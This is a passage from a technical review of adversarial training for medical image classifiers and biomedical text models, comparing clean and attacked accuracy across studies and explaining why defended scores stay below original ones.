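The results may not carry over to full-size scans either. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested networks on three non-medical image collections at resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels on a side. Attacks generally needed a smaller average change per pixel at higher resolutions, even against adversarially trained networks.

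### What a usable report must include

To let a reader calculate and interpret a recovered share, a study should report:

- clean and attacked accuracy, with and without the defence, for the same named model and test set (or sensitivity or AUROC if the disease is rare);
- the attack, its perturbation limit, the scale of the input values, and the number and size of its steps;
- whether the researchers rebuilt the attack against the complete defended model, including any filters;
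- how they defined attack success, and whether changes are relative or in percentage points;
- the number of test images, the mix of classes and the variation between training runs;
- for distillation, the temperature in training and in use, and the score of the same network trained without distillation.

The formula for the recovered share doesn't use the defended model's accuracy on clean data, so a paper can easily leave this figure out. Sadik and colleagues omit it from their test of transformers on skin images. Readers can therefore calculate how much adversarial training recovered, but not how much it reduced accuracy on clean images.

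*CAMEO* (2026), a study of fairness in diagnosing skin conditions, reports accuracy under FGSM at several perturbation limits. The limits apply to normalised inputs, and the test set has 342 images. One model's accuracy falls from 84.8% to 8.5% at a limit of 0.01. Carlini and colleagues recommend raising the limit until the attack succeeds every time, because an attack that still fails at very large limits is probably faulty.

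The attack in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) alters X-rays with an image generator and has no pixel limit, so a clinician checked whether the original diagnosis still applied. The clinician's interpretation stayed the same in 95.9% of cases. None of the defences in the study restored the classifier's performance to its level on clean images.

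## Chest X-rays, mammograms and biomedical text: keeping accuracy on unattacked data

Adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy, as it did by more than 12 points on the two-class eye images of Dong and colleagues. Not every study finds such a loss. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, reported that adversarially trained networks can diagnose as well as ordinary ones if they have enough training data and normalise clean and attacked images separately. (The lead author is not the Han of the smooth ECG attack.)

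### Batch normalisation with one or two sets of parameters

Many image networks apply batch normalisation, the rescaling step mentioned earlier, after each layer of filters. For each filter's output $h$, it computes

$$\hat{h} = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that output over the current batch of images, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers that rescale and shift the result. At test time, when there may be only one scan to classify, the network uses running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from training.

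Mixing clean and attacked images in a batch can cause trouble because the two kinds may produce different values. Suppose a filter's output averages 1 on clean images and 3 on attacked ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. The mixed batch has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a typical clean image is normalized to −0.7 and a typical attacked one to +0.7. The next layer has to handle both with the same weights. If each kind has its own $\mu$ and $\sigma$, both are normalized to 0. Xie and Yuille proposed this separation for everyday photographs in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019).

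Han and colleagues gave their network two complete sets of normalisation parameters, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and shared everything else. A training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of 64 clean images and attack each with 10 steps of PGD, at a perturbation limit of 0.005 (just over one brightness step).
2. Pass the clean images through the network with the clean set and compute the loss.
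3. Pass the attacked images through the same filters with the attacked set and compute the loss.
4. Add the two losses and update the network.

With $\phi$ for the shared parameters and $n_c$ and $n_a$ for the clean and attacked sets, the goal is

$$\min_{\phi,\,n_c,\,n_a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(\phi, n_c; x, y) + \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\leq\epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\phi, n_a; x+\delta, y)\right].$$

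The filters learn from both kinds of image, but each normalisation set learns only from its own.

### X-rays, knee MRI and CT

Han and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 191,027 chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection, 3,081 knee MRI slices and 6,691 chest CT patches. Adversarial training with a single normalisation set lowered the AUC significantly on the knee and CT images. The drop was smaller on the much larger X-ray collection. They report that with two sets, AUC, sensitivity and specificity did not differ significantly from those under ordinary training on any of the three collections, though they plot the AUCs without giving the values.

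Finding no significant difference is weaker evidence that the two models perform equally well than it sounds. Han and colleagues required p to be below 0.001 and estimated it by shuffling the models' predictions 1,000 times, so a difference counted only if no shuffle produced a larger one. The X-ray test set also had only 202 scans. If 60 of them showed a disease and the AUC was 0.85, the standard error of the AUC would be about 0.03, so the test could easily miss a real drop of several hundredths.

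An external test on 22,433 X-rays from another institution was much better suited to finding small differences. The network with two sets again beat the one with a single set and came close to the ordinary network, though it did slightly worse on enlarged hearts, fluid in the lungs and collapsed lung tissue. The loss of accuracy on unattacked X-rays from new patients was therefore small but probably not zero.

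Han and colleagues also repeated the training with 1% and 10% of the X-rays. For an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and a collapsed lung, the network with a single set did about as well with 10% of the data as with all of it, while the network with two sets kept improving. Both adversarially trained networks did worse than the ordinary one on pneumonia, which appears in only 2.4% of the collection.

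Adversarial training also had a benefit that doesn't depend on anyone attacking. Six radiologists rated saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's loss, for 100 images of each kind. The scale ran from 0 (no relation to the disease) to 5 (points clearly to it):

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial, one set | Adversarial, two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
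| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

Training on images with random noise did not have the same effect. One radiologist gave the maps from networks trained this way average ratings of 1.14 and 1.35, compared with 2.14 for maps from adversarially trained networks. But even the best averages fall between "doubtful" (2) and "definite partial" (3) on the rating scale. Han and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such maps improve diagnosis.

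### Which set runs at test time

A network with two normalisation sets uses only one at a time, so someone has to choose between them. The high AUC on clean X-rays almost certainly comes from the clean set, while the robustness seems to come from the attacked set. When Han and colleagues kept the filters fixed and switched between the sets, the loss surface changed dramatically. With the clean set, the network's layers related to one another much as they do in an ordinary network, and with the attacked set, much as they do after adversarial training with a single set. The article's text doesn't give an attacked AUC for the network running on its clean set, which a hospital would need to know.

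Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, measured both settings on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, at a perturbation limit of 8/255:

| Normalisation | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set for all images | 88.1% | 49.8% | 7.0% |
| Two sets, running the clean one | 94.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Two sets, running the attacked one | 82.8% | 51.3% | 46.2% |
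| Separate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ only, running the clean ones | 89.2% | 49.5% | 43.0% |

Running the clean set leaves the network as vulnerable as one without adversarial training, and running the attacked set lowers clean accuracy by 12 points. The scores of 94.9% and 46.2% shouldn't be read as one model's performance, because they come from two settings that can't be used at the same time. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) makes the same objection, that test images don't come labelled as clean or attacked. A hospital could add a detector to choose the set, but an attacker who knew about the detector would try to fool it too.

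In the row for a single set, a network trained on mixed batches scored 49.8% under PGD but only 7.0% under AutoAttack. Other clinical models might show a similar drop, since Joel and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Shao and colleagues all trained on mixed batches and none of them ran AutoAttack. The cancer study by Joel and colleagues is probably less affected, because it used VGG16, which in its usual form has no batch normalisation.

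Zhang and colleagues also dispute the explanation for why two sets help. Separating only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ worked nearly as well as separating everything, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ differed no more between clean and attacked images than between clean images and images with equally strong random noise. Differences in $\mu$ and $\sigma$ therefore explain at most part of the benefit. The last row of the table, where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are shared, is the most useful for a clinic because both of its scores belong to a single setting. But doubling the perturbation limit for training and testing reduced that setting's accuracy under AutoAttack to zero.

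Wang and colleagues removed batch normalisation from ResNet-50 and trained the network on equal numbers of clean and attacked ImageNet photographs. It scored 74.1% on clean images, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network and 59.3% for one trained on the same mixture with batch normalisation. Removing batch normalisation therefore reduced the loss in clean accuracy from 17 points to 2, with no choice to make at test time. But under a shortened AutoAttack at 8/255 the network scored only 9.4%, a recovered share of 12%, so most of the damage from the attack remained.

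### Microscope slides of kidney and stomach cancer

Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), three of whom worked on the X-ray study, tested the two-set method again in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*. They trained networks to tell apart three types of kidney cancer or two types of stomach cancer on microscope slides, and tested each task on 249 patients from a different hospital. The table gives AUROCs with one normalisation set, under PGD at a limit of 0.0015 (0.4 of a brightness step if pixel values run from 0 to 1).

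| Task | Network | Clean, undefended | Attacked, undefended | Clean, defended | Attacked, defended | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | ResNet | 0.960 | 0.429 | 0.954 | 0.932 | 95% |
| Kidney | Vision transformer | 0.958 | 0.827 | 0.938 | 0.906 | 60% |
| Stomach | ResNet | 0.782 | 0.000 | 0.754 | 0.595 | 76% |

The kidney result for ResNet is about as good as any in the clinical literature, although the attack's perturbation limit was tiny. Adversarial training lowered the AUROC on unattacked images by 0.006 and recovered 95% of the AUROC lost under attack, without a second normalisation set. With two sets, the AUROC on unattacked images was slightly lower, at 0.946, and Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found no additional robustness. This fits poorly with the advice of Han and colleagues, but the scores with two sets varied a lot between training runs, so the difference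 may be due to chance.

On 450 image tiles of kidney tissue, AutoAttack's success rate at the same limit fell from 48.7% to 6.9% after adversarial training, which supports the ResNet result. AdvDrop's success rate at its strongest setting rose from 55.8% to 75.8% after the same training. This attack removes detail from an image instead of adding a perturbation. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues warn that these defences require precise knowledge of the attack.

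The undefended vision transformer kept an AUROC of 0.827 under an attack that reduced ResNet's to 0.429, with no loss of performance on clean slides. Adversarial training still improved the transformer's performance at this attack limit. At a limit of 0.00025, however, the defended transformer scored 0.932 and the undefended one 0.944, because the training reduced performance more than the attack did.

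### Robust feature learning for mammograms

Hao, Arefan and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, tried to avoid losing accuracy on unattacked data by changing the loss function instead of the normalisation. They used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women at one institution, 366 of whom had cancer, and another 5,202 mammograms from a public Chinese collection (CMMD). Half of each training batch was clean and half attacked, as in the study by Joel and colleagues, and the network was again VGG16.

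Their idea was to reward the network for relying on features that go with the correct label in both kinds of image. They added this term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = -\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} s\left(\left|f_{ij}(x)\cdot y\right|\right).$$

$f_{ij}$ is the value at position $(i,j)$ in the network's last layer of filters, which is $H$ by $W$. The label $y$ is +1 for cancer and −1 otherwise, and $s$ is a function that squashes large values.

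As printed, the formula rewards large feature values whether or not they go with cancer, which isn't what Hao and colleagues intend. Because $y$ is either +1 or −1, the absolute value of $f_{ij}\cdot y$ equals the absolute value of $f_{ij}$, so the label has no effect. The term also has opposite signs for clean and attacked images in the combined objective, which may be a misprint. Any benefit may therefore have a different cause from the one they give.

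The table shows AUCs averaged over five splits of the data, with the recovered share in brackets:

| Training | Institution, clean | Institution, attacked | CMMD, clean | CMMD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.692 | 0.588 | 0.649 | 0.415 |
| Attacked images only | 0.617 | 0.569 (−18%) | 0.455 | 0.437 (9%) |
| Clean and attacked | 0.657 | 0.596 (8%) | 0.678 | 0.663 (106%) |
| Clean and attacked, with robust feature learning | 0.693 | 0.678 (87%) | 0.688 | 0.673 (110%) |
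| TRADES | 0.637 | 0.632 (42%) | 0.648 | 0.619 (87%) |
| Separate normalisation | 0.541 | 0.547 (−39%) | 0.547 | 0.555 (60%) |

Robust feature learning did not lower AUC on clean images in either collection. On CMMD, training on a mix of clean and attacked images did nearly as well without the robust feature learning term, so the term added little. It seems to have made a large difference on the institution's own mammograms, but the attacked AUC without it varied widely across the five splits, with a standard deviation of 0.094. Hao and colleagues' p-values are for comparisons between their method and training on attacked images only, so they don't show whether the term improves mixed training.

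The attack was also extremely weak. Hao and colleagues trained at a perturbation limit of 0.01 but tested at 0.0001, to keep the changes invisible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of a brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the image in that format would round it away. The recovered shares on CMMD are above 100% because the defended networks outperformed the ordinary one even on clean images, but an AUC of 0.69 is still poor for diagnosing cancer.

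Separate normalisation did badly in this test, which Hao and colleagues blame on the difficulty of choosing the right set for a test image. That can't be the whole explanation, because the clean set should have kept the clean AUC near 0.69 and the attacked set should have given good scores under attack. Neither happened, which suggests that the training itself failed.

The same group had presented its work at a radiology conference in 2023. AuntMinnie's *New AI training strategies stiffen defense against adversarial attacks* lists the same AUCs as the later paper for ordinary training, plain mixed training, TRADES and separate normalisation. For robust feature learning, it lists only 0.683 on clean data and 0.637 under attack. That is a recovered share of 47%, compared with 87% in the later paper, which doesn't mention the change.

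The conference talk also covered a different attack, in which an image generator adds cancerous-looking or healthy-looking features to a mammogram. Routine adversarial training on these images raised the AUC under attack from 0.461 to 0.999 but lowered the clean AUC from 0.668 to 0.412, which is worse than chance. The researchers attributed this to label leakage, in which the network had probably learned to treat added healthy-looking features as a sign of cancer. When they added features regardless of the label, the AUC was 0.637 under attack and 0.630 on clean mammograms. This recovered 85% of the AUC lost to the attack and lowered the clean AUC by 0.038.

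### Changing letters and words

Attackers alter text by changing letters or exchanging whole words for near-synonyms, because they can't add a tiny amount to a word as they can to a pixel value. They may replace, insert, delete or swap letters, and they try to keep the text readable. Misspellings work because many language models split rare words into fragments. For example, "placebo" may be a single unit in a model's vocabulary, while "plaecbo" is split into pieces that seldom appeared together in the training data.

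Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, ran four such attacks. HotFlip needs the model's gradients. A language model represents each letter or word as a vector, and the gradient gives an estimate of how much the loss would rise if the vector $e_b$ replaced $e_a$:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx (e_b - e_a)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_a}\mathcal{L}.$$

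HotFlip searches for the combination of replacements that raises the loss most. DeepWordBug and TextFooler need only the model's outputs. They find the most influential words by testing how the output changes without them, then misspell those words or replace them with synonyms. TextBugger can work with access to the model's internals or with its outputs alone.

A synonym attack may change the right answer, which a pixel attack with a small limit seldom does. In one of Moradi and Samwald's examples, an ECG finding implies that the patient has an "acute" heart attack. When the attack changes "acute" to "severe", the model no longer classifies the statement as following from the finding. They count this as an error, but "acute" describes a sudden onset, not severity, so the model's new answer is arguably correct.

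### Gains on clean text

Moradi and Samwald tested four language models pre-trained on biomedical or scientific text, including BioBERT, on five tasks. Letter changes lowered the scores by 21.0 points on average and word changes by 18.9. They then trained the models again on a mixture of the original text and attacked versions of it. The scores below are averages over the four models, with letter and word attacks in both training and testing:

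| Task | Clean, before | Attacked, before | Clean, after | Attacked, after | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between disease and treatment | 90.8 | 71.2 | 94.4 | 86.1 | 76% |
| Whether one clinical sentence follows from another | 86.2 | 67.7 | 89.7 | 79.6 | 64% |
| Similarity of clinical sentences | 87.3 | 68.4 | 91.2 | 79.1 | 56% |
| Role of a sentence in an abstract | 92.0 | 67.9 | 94.4 | 84.1 | 67% |
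| Answering research questions | 82.5 | 63.4 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 65% |

After adversarial training, the models scored 2 to 4 points higher on clean text in every task. Averaged over all versions of the training, including those that altered only letters or only words, the gain was 2.4 points on clean text and 11.3 under attack. Scores under attack remained 5 to 8 points below the original clean scores, so keeping or improving performance on clean text does not imply full recovery under attack. The share of lost performance recovered may also be too high, since Moradi and Samwald don't describe building new attacks against the retrained models.

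The gain on clean text probably arises because the attacked sentences work as extra training data. Doctors misspell words, and two doctors may describe the same finding differently. A reworded sentence with its correct label is therefore much like a new example of real clinical writing, whereas a scan with an optimised pixel pattern is unlike anything a scanner produces. Moradi and Samwald also seem to have generated their attacked sentences once, before retraining, so their models had an easier task than under PGD training.

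Two patterns in the results support this explanation. Training on word changes improved clean scores by about 2.7 points and training on misspellings by only 1.3, although misspellings gave more protection against attacks. The clean gain was also largest for sentence similarity (3.9 points), which had 675 training pairs, and smallest for classifying the role of sentences in abstracts (2.3 points), which had 190,000 training examples. Moradi and Samwald could have tested the explanation by training the same models on randomly chosen synonyms and misspellings. If these improved clean scores as much, the attack would have contributed nothing to the gain.

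Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, did train on changes that nobody had optimised. They swapped neighbouring letters, hit a neighbouring key or substituted a medical synonym, without looking for the most damaging choice. For a BERT language model pre-trained on medical abstracts, the F1 scores for finding the names of diseases were:

| Change | Clean, before | Changed, before | Clean, after | Changed, after | Recovered share |
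|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0.838 | 0.362 | 0.818 | 0.814 | 95% |
| Neighbouring key | 0.838 | 0.368 | 0.844 | 0.717 | 74% |
| Swapped letters | 0.838 | 0.441 | 0.841 | 0.759 | 80% |

The score on unattacked data changed by at most 0.02, without the 2 to 4 point improvement that Moradi and Samwald found. For chemical names, the recovered shares were 93%, 58% and 23%.

Araujo and colleagues conclude that adversarial training had no significant impact on clean text. Their results support this for finding names but not for their other task, judging how similar two biomedical sentences are. In that task, the correlation with human ratings on clean text fell in all six comparisons, by between 0.002 and 0.263. The largest drop, from 0.829 to 0.566, came from training on swapped letters. These correlations are very noisy because the collection has only 100 sentence pairs, but they are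 a reason not to assume that training on attacked text always helps.

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that adversarially trained a text-only medical language model and reported scores on both clean and attacked text. *SafeMed-R1* comes closest, but it works with images, and its headline figures don't show whether adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean data. The improvement on clean text that Moradi and Samwald measured in 2021 may not carry over to current language models, which are far larger than BioBERT, with its 110 million parameters, and have already seen many misspellings and synonyms. They probably have less to gain from a few thousand more.

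## Why the defended score stays below the original

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy in most of the clinical studies, and an attack then lowers accuracy further. One explanation for both losses is that ordinary networks rely on nonrobust features, the fragile patterns that Maliamanis and colleagues tried to train their networks not to use. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues tested whether medical images contain such features and how much accuracy depends on them.

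They used five tasks from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images: tissue types on pathology slides, pneumonia on chest X-rays, retinal disease, organs on CT slices and breast ultrasound. For each task they built a training set in which only nonrobust features match the labels:

1. Train a network on the original images and labels.
2. Take every training image that the network classifies correctly, and pick a class for it at random.
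3. Run 100 steps of PGD, with a limit of 4/255, so that the network assigns the image to the random class.
4. Record the random class as the image's label.
5. Train a new network on these images, and test it on untouched images with their correct labels.

An X-ray that shows pneumonia may end up labelled "normal". A radiologist would see an ordinary pneumonia X-ray with the wrong label. The visible signs of disease no longer predict the label, so a network that learned only from these signs would do no better than chance on the test images.

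The new networks did much better than chance, scoring 59.24% on pathology, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. These are balanced accuracies (accuracy averaged across the classes), so a network can't get them by always giving the most common answer. PGD may have pushed some visible features slightly towards the new class, which would account for part of the score. But it's hard to see how a change of four brightness steps could add visible signs of pneumonia, so most of the score probably comes from nonrobust features.

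Mouton and colleagues then trained networks adversarially, which discourages them from using these features. Balanced accuracy on clean images fell by 2 to 12 points, depending on the task. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the defended networks kept 57% to 74%, while the ordinary ones kept almost nothing.

### Clean cost and the loss that remains

The distance between the original score and the defended score under attack is the sum of two losses:

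$$\underbrace{C_0 - A_1}_{\text{whole gap}} = \underbrace{(C_0 - C_1)}_{\text{clean cost}} + \underbrace{(C_1 - A_1)}_{\text{loss still caused by the attack}}.$$

$C_0$ is the undefended network's clean score, $C_1$ the defended network's clean score and $A_1$ its score under attack. Mouton and colleagues print the undefended clean score for only two of the tasks and show the others in a chart, so the whole gap can be split exactly for those two:

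| Task | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | AutoAttack, defended | Clean cost | Loss still caused by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology | 88.55% | 76.08% | 57.45% | 12.5 | 18.6 |
| Retina | 82.90% | 72.60% | 59.00% | 10.3 | 13.6 |
| Pneumonia | | 83.68% | 73.85% | | 9.8 |
| Organs | | 73.71% | 67.88% | | 5.8 |
| Breast | | 74.75% | 64.79% | | 10.0 |

Defended models recover 65% of the performance lost to the attack on pathology images and 71% on retinal images. About 40% of the remaining gap, or 10 to 12 points, comes from the defense lowering scores on clean images, so even complete immunity to the attack would not recover those points.

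Losing useful nonrobust features would naturally explain the drop in clean accuracy, but the experiment doesn't prove that it does. Adversarial training is also a harder learning problem, so a network may do worse on clean images simply because it has learned the robust features less well. Han and colleagues suspected that other groups had lost clean accuracy mostly because they used a single set of normalisation parameters.

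Giving up nonrobust features helped on corrupted images. Mouton and colleagues tested the networks on images with noise, blur, altered contrast, JPEG compression and similar damage, none of it optimised to fool a network. Adversarial training raised the average score from 24.89% to 45.78% on pathology and from 27.72% to 60.90% on retinal images. It helped on every task except pneumonia. Given the losses on clean images, the defended network would be the better choice once about 37% of pathology images, or about 24% of retinal images, were as badly damaged as those in the test. Most clinics would hope to have fewer damaged images than that, but a hospital with an older scanner might have that many.

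Mouton and colleagues used images only 32 pixels on a side and one type of convolutional network without pre-training. They didn't train the ordinary networks on noisy or blurred images, which could have narrowed the difference on corrupted images. Doubling the limit to 8/255 lowered the defended networks' clean scores slightly further but didn't change the overall pattern.

### A strong feature and 900 weak ones

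Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had described a simple case in which the clean cost is unavoidable. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. One feature matches the label 95% of the time, and $d$ other features are each only faintly related to it:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } 0.95\\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

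The second expression means that each weak feature follows a bell curve with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. If there are 900 weak features and $\eta = 0.1$, the sign of a single feature matches the label only 54% of the time. The average of all 900 still has a mean of $0.1y$, but its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{900}$, or 0.033. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

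If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.2, the mean of each weak feature can move from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, so their average points to the wrong class with the same near certainty. The strong feature moves only from 1 to 0.8 and keeps its sign.

| What the classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 54% | 46% |
| The average of 900 weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
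| The strong feature | 95% | 95% |

A model trained in the ordinary way relies on the average because it is more accurate. Adversarial training makes the model rely on the strong feature instead, which lowers clean accuracy by almost 5 points.

Combining the features more cleverly doesn't avoid the problem. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of clean inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes mistakes on at most 1% of all inputs, so it must get at least four fifths of these cases right by relying on the weak features over the strong one. But when an attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose strong feature is right, the result looks exactly like one of these cases from the opposite class. The classifier again relies on the weak features and misclassifies the input. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the clean error is at most $\delta$, the attacked accuracy is at most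 $19\delta$. The limit is 19% for a classifier with 99% clean accuracy and 76% for one with 96%.

More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the data. The example also suggests why attacks transfer between models. Networks trained on the same task are likely to add up the same weak features, so a perturbation that reverses those features for one network also reverses them for the others.

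A real scan isn't a list of independent features, and nobody has measured how much of a diagnosis depends on patterns like the 900. But the example is more plausible for medicine because Mouton and colleagues found that a network reached 59% on nine kinds of tissue in pathology images from nonrobust patterns alone.

### TRADES as a dial

If clean accuracy and robustness conflict, someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. TRADES, the training method that Mouton and colleagues used, makes the choice explicit. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting a model's error under attack:

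$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

$R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of inputs the model gets wrong without an attack. $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share it gets right but that are close enough to the boundary between classes for an attacker to push them across. The accuracy a defense loses on unattacked inputs is an increase in $R_{\text{nat}}$, and the accuracy still lost to the attack is the remaining $R_{\text{bdy}}$. Defensive distillation mostly hid gradients and did little to reduce either term.

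TRADES gives each term its own part of the loss:

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\leq\epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x), f(x'))\right].$$

The first part penalises wrong answers on clean images. The second compares the model's output on a clean image with its output on the attacked version and penalises any difference, whether or not the answer is correct. The number $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, works as a dial between the two. They turned it on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and 20 steps of PGD at a limit of 0.031:

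| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing the weight on robustness helps most when the weight is low. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of accuracy under attack and lowers clean accuracy by 4 points. Raising it from 3 to 5 adds 1 point under attack and lowers clean accuracy by 2. On handwritten digits, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that digits are an easier task.

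Mouton and colleagues report results only for $\beta = 5$. A lower value would probably have kept more clean accuracy but reduced the score under AutoAttack, so some of the 12 points they lost on pathology images may come from this choice of $\beta$.

Giving stability too much weight can also produce a useless model, because an attack cannot change the output of a model that gives every patient the same diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues constructed a case in which the correct label alternates in narrow stripes, each as wide as the perturbation limit. The most accurate classifier makes no errors on clean inputs but fails on every attacked one. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half of both clean and attacked inputs, so it ranks higher if judged on attacked accuracy alone.

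### Too few images

The loss that remains under attack may be an ordinary failure to generalize to new data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network with PGD on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. Under attack, it classified nearly all of those photographs correctly but only 47% of new ones. Its clean accuracy on new photographs was about 87%. The network was large enough, and the attack in training strong enough, for it to become robust on the images it had seen.

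They explained this with a model in which each class is a cloud of points in $d$ dimensions. The two class centres have coordinates of about +1 or −1, and the noise in each coordinate is much larger, about $d^{1/4}$. A single labelled example is enough to classify new points with at most 1% error. The weights of a classifier built from one example are mostly noise, but the noise cancels out over many coordinates.

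For an attacker, the noise doesn't cancel. The attacker moves every coordinate in whichever direction its weight makes harmful, so a large noisy weight gives the attacker as much leverage as a large correct one. Averaging over $n$ examples shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. To make the attacker's leverage smaller than the real difference between the classes, the number of examples has to grow roughly as

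$$n \propto \epsilon^2\sqrt{d}.$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better than this. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, and for one of 224 by 224 it is about 388. By this formula, a model for full-size medical images would need about seven times as many training examples as one for small images to be equally robust. That figure is only rough, because neighbouring pixels in a scan look alike and so add less information than independent coordinates would. Larger images would still need more examples, which is a problem for hospitals because they tend to have larger images than the standard benchmarks and far fewer of them.

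On a dataset of street-number photographs with more than 600,000 training images, accuracy on clean images levelled off with much less training data than accuracy on attacked images did, which matches the theory.

A shortage of training data explains the MedMNIST results less well. The breast and pneumonia collections are much smaller than the others, yet their defended networks lost only about 10 points under AutoAttack, compared with nearly 19 on pathology. Pathology has nine classes and the other two tasks have two, which may outweigh the difference in data. To check whether a lack of data is the cause, researchers could also report accuracy under attack on the training images. High accuracy on those images but low accuracy on the test images would mean that the network needs more data, whereas low accuracy on both would point to the network, the training method or a real conflict between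 accuracy and robustness. Mouton and colleagues don't report accuracy under attack on the training images.

When training data is very scarce, adversarial training can even improve performance on clean inputs. Tsipras and colleagues found this mainly on images of digits, and adversarial training began to reduce clean performance as they added more images. The attacked versions act as extra training examples when data is scarce, much as they seem to have done in Moradi and Samwald's clinical text tasks.

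### Training for too long

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long training harms adversarially trained networks, although it rarely harms ordinary ones. The error on attacked test images reaches its minimum at some point, usually just after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the parameter updates). It then rises while the error on attacked training images continues to fall. They call this robust overfitting.

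| Images | Limit | Lowest error under attack | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street numbers | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Rice and colleagues found that training for too long lowered accuracy under attack by 8 points on CIFAR-10. Stopping at the right moment brought plain PGD training to an error under attack of 43.2%, level with the 43.4% published for TRADES, which had also depended on an early stop. Of the other remedies they tried, including penalties on large weights and altered copies of the images, only adding unlabelled images sometimes did better. The lowest errors are slightly optimistic because they used the test images to choose when to stop. A hospital would have to set aside other images for that choice, and it may not have many to spare.

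Robust overfitting quite possibly lowered the scores in some of the clinical studies. Joel and colleagues, for example, made many passes through small datasets and don't mention early stopping. But it can't be the main reason for the gap in general, because Mouton and colleagues chose their stopping point on attacked validation images and their defended networks still lost 6 to 19 points under attack.

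Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* They prove that a large enough network can fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on new inputs, if the underlying data are clean and the classes are well separated. Even then, some gap remains between clean and attacked performance.

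### Network size

Many medical models start from networks designed for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, asked whether such networks are too large for tasks with two or four classes. They trained four ResNets with 8 to 50 layers and a simple network with five convolutional layers on chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans.

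After ordinary training, all five models had clean accuracies of 95% to 97%, but PGD affected them very differently. On chest X-rays at a limit of 1, the five-layer network kept 88.4%, ResNet-8 kept 15.1% and ResNet-50 kept 0.8%. (The unit is almost certainly one brightness step, since the limits go up to 10 but the pixel values only go up to 1.) Rodriguez and colleagues recommend that practitioners who can't defend a model choose the smallest one that is accurate enough.

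The advice is sensible, but 88.4% is suspiciously high for an undefended network. The network may have produced such extreme scores that its gradients vanished, as they do after defensive distillation. Rodriguez and colleagues ran no attack that works without gradients.
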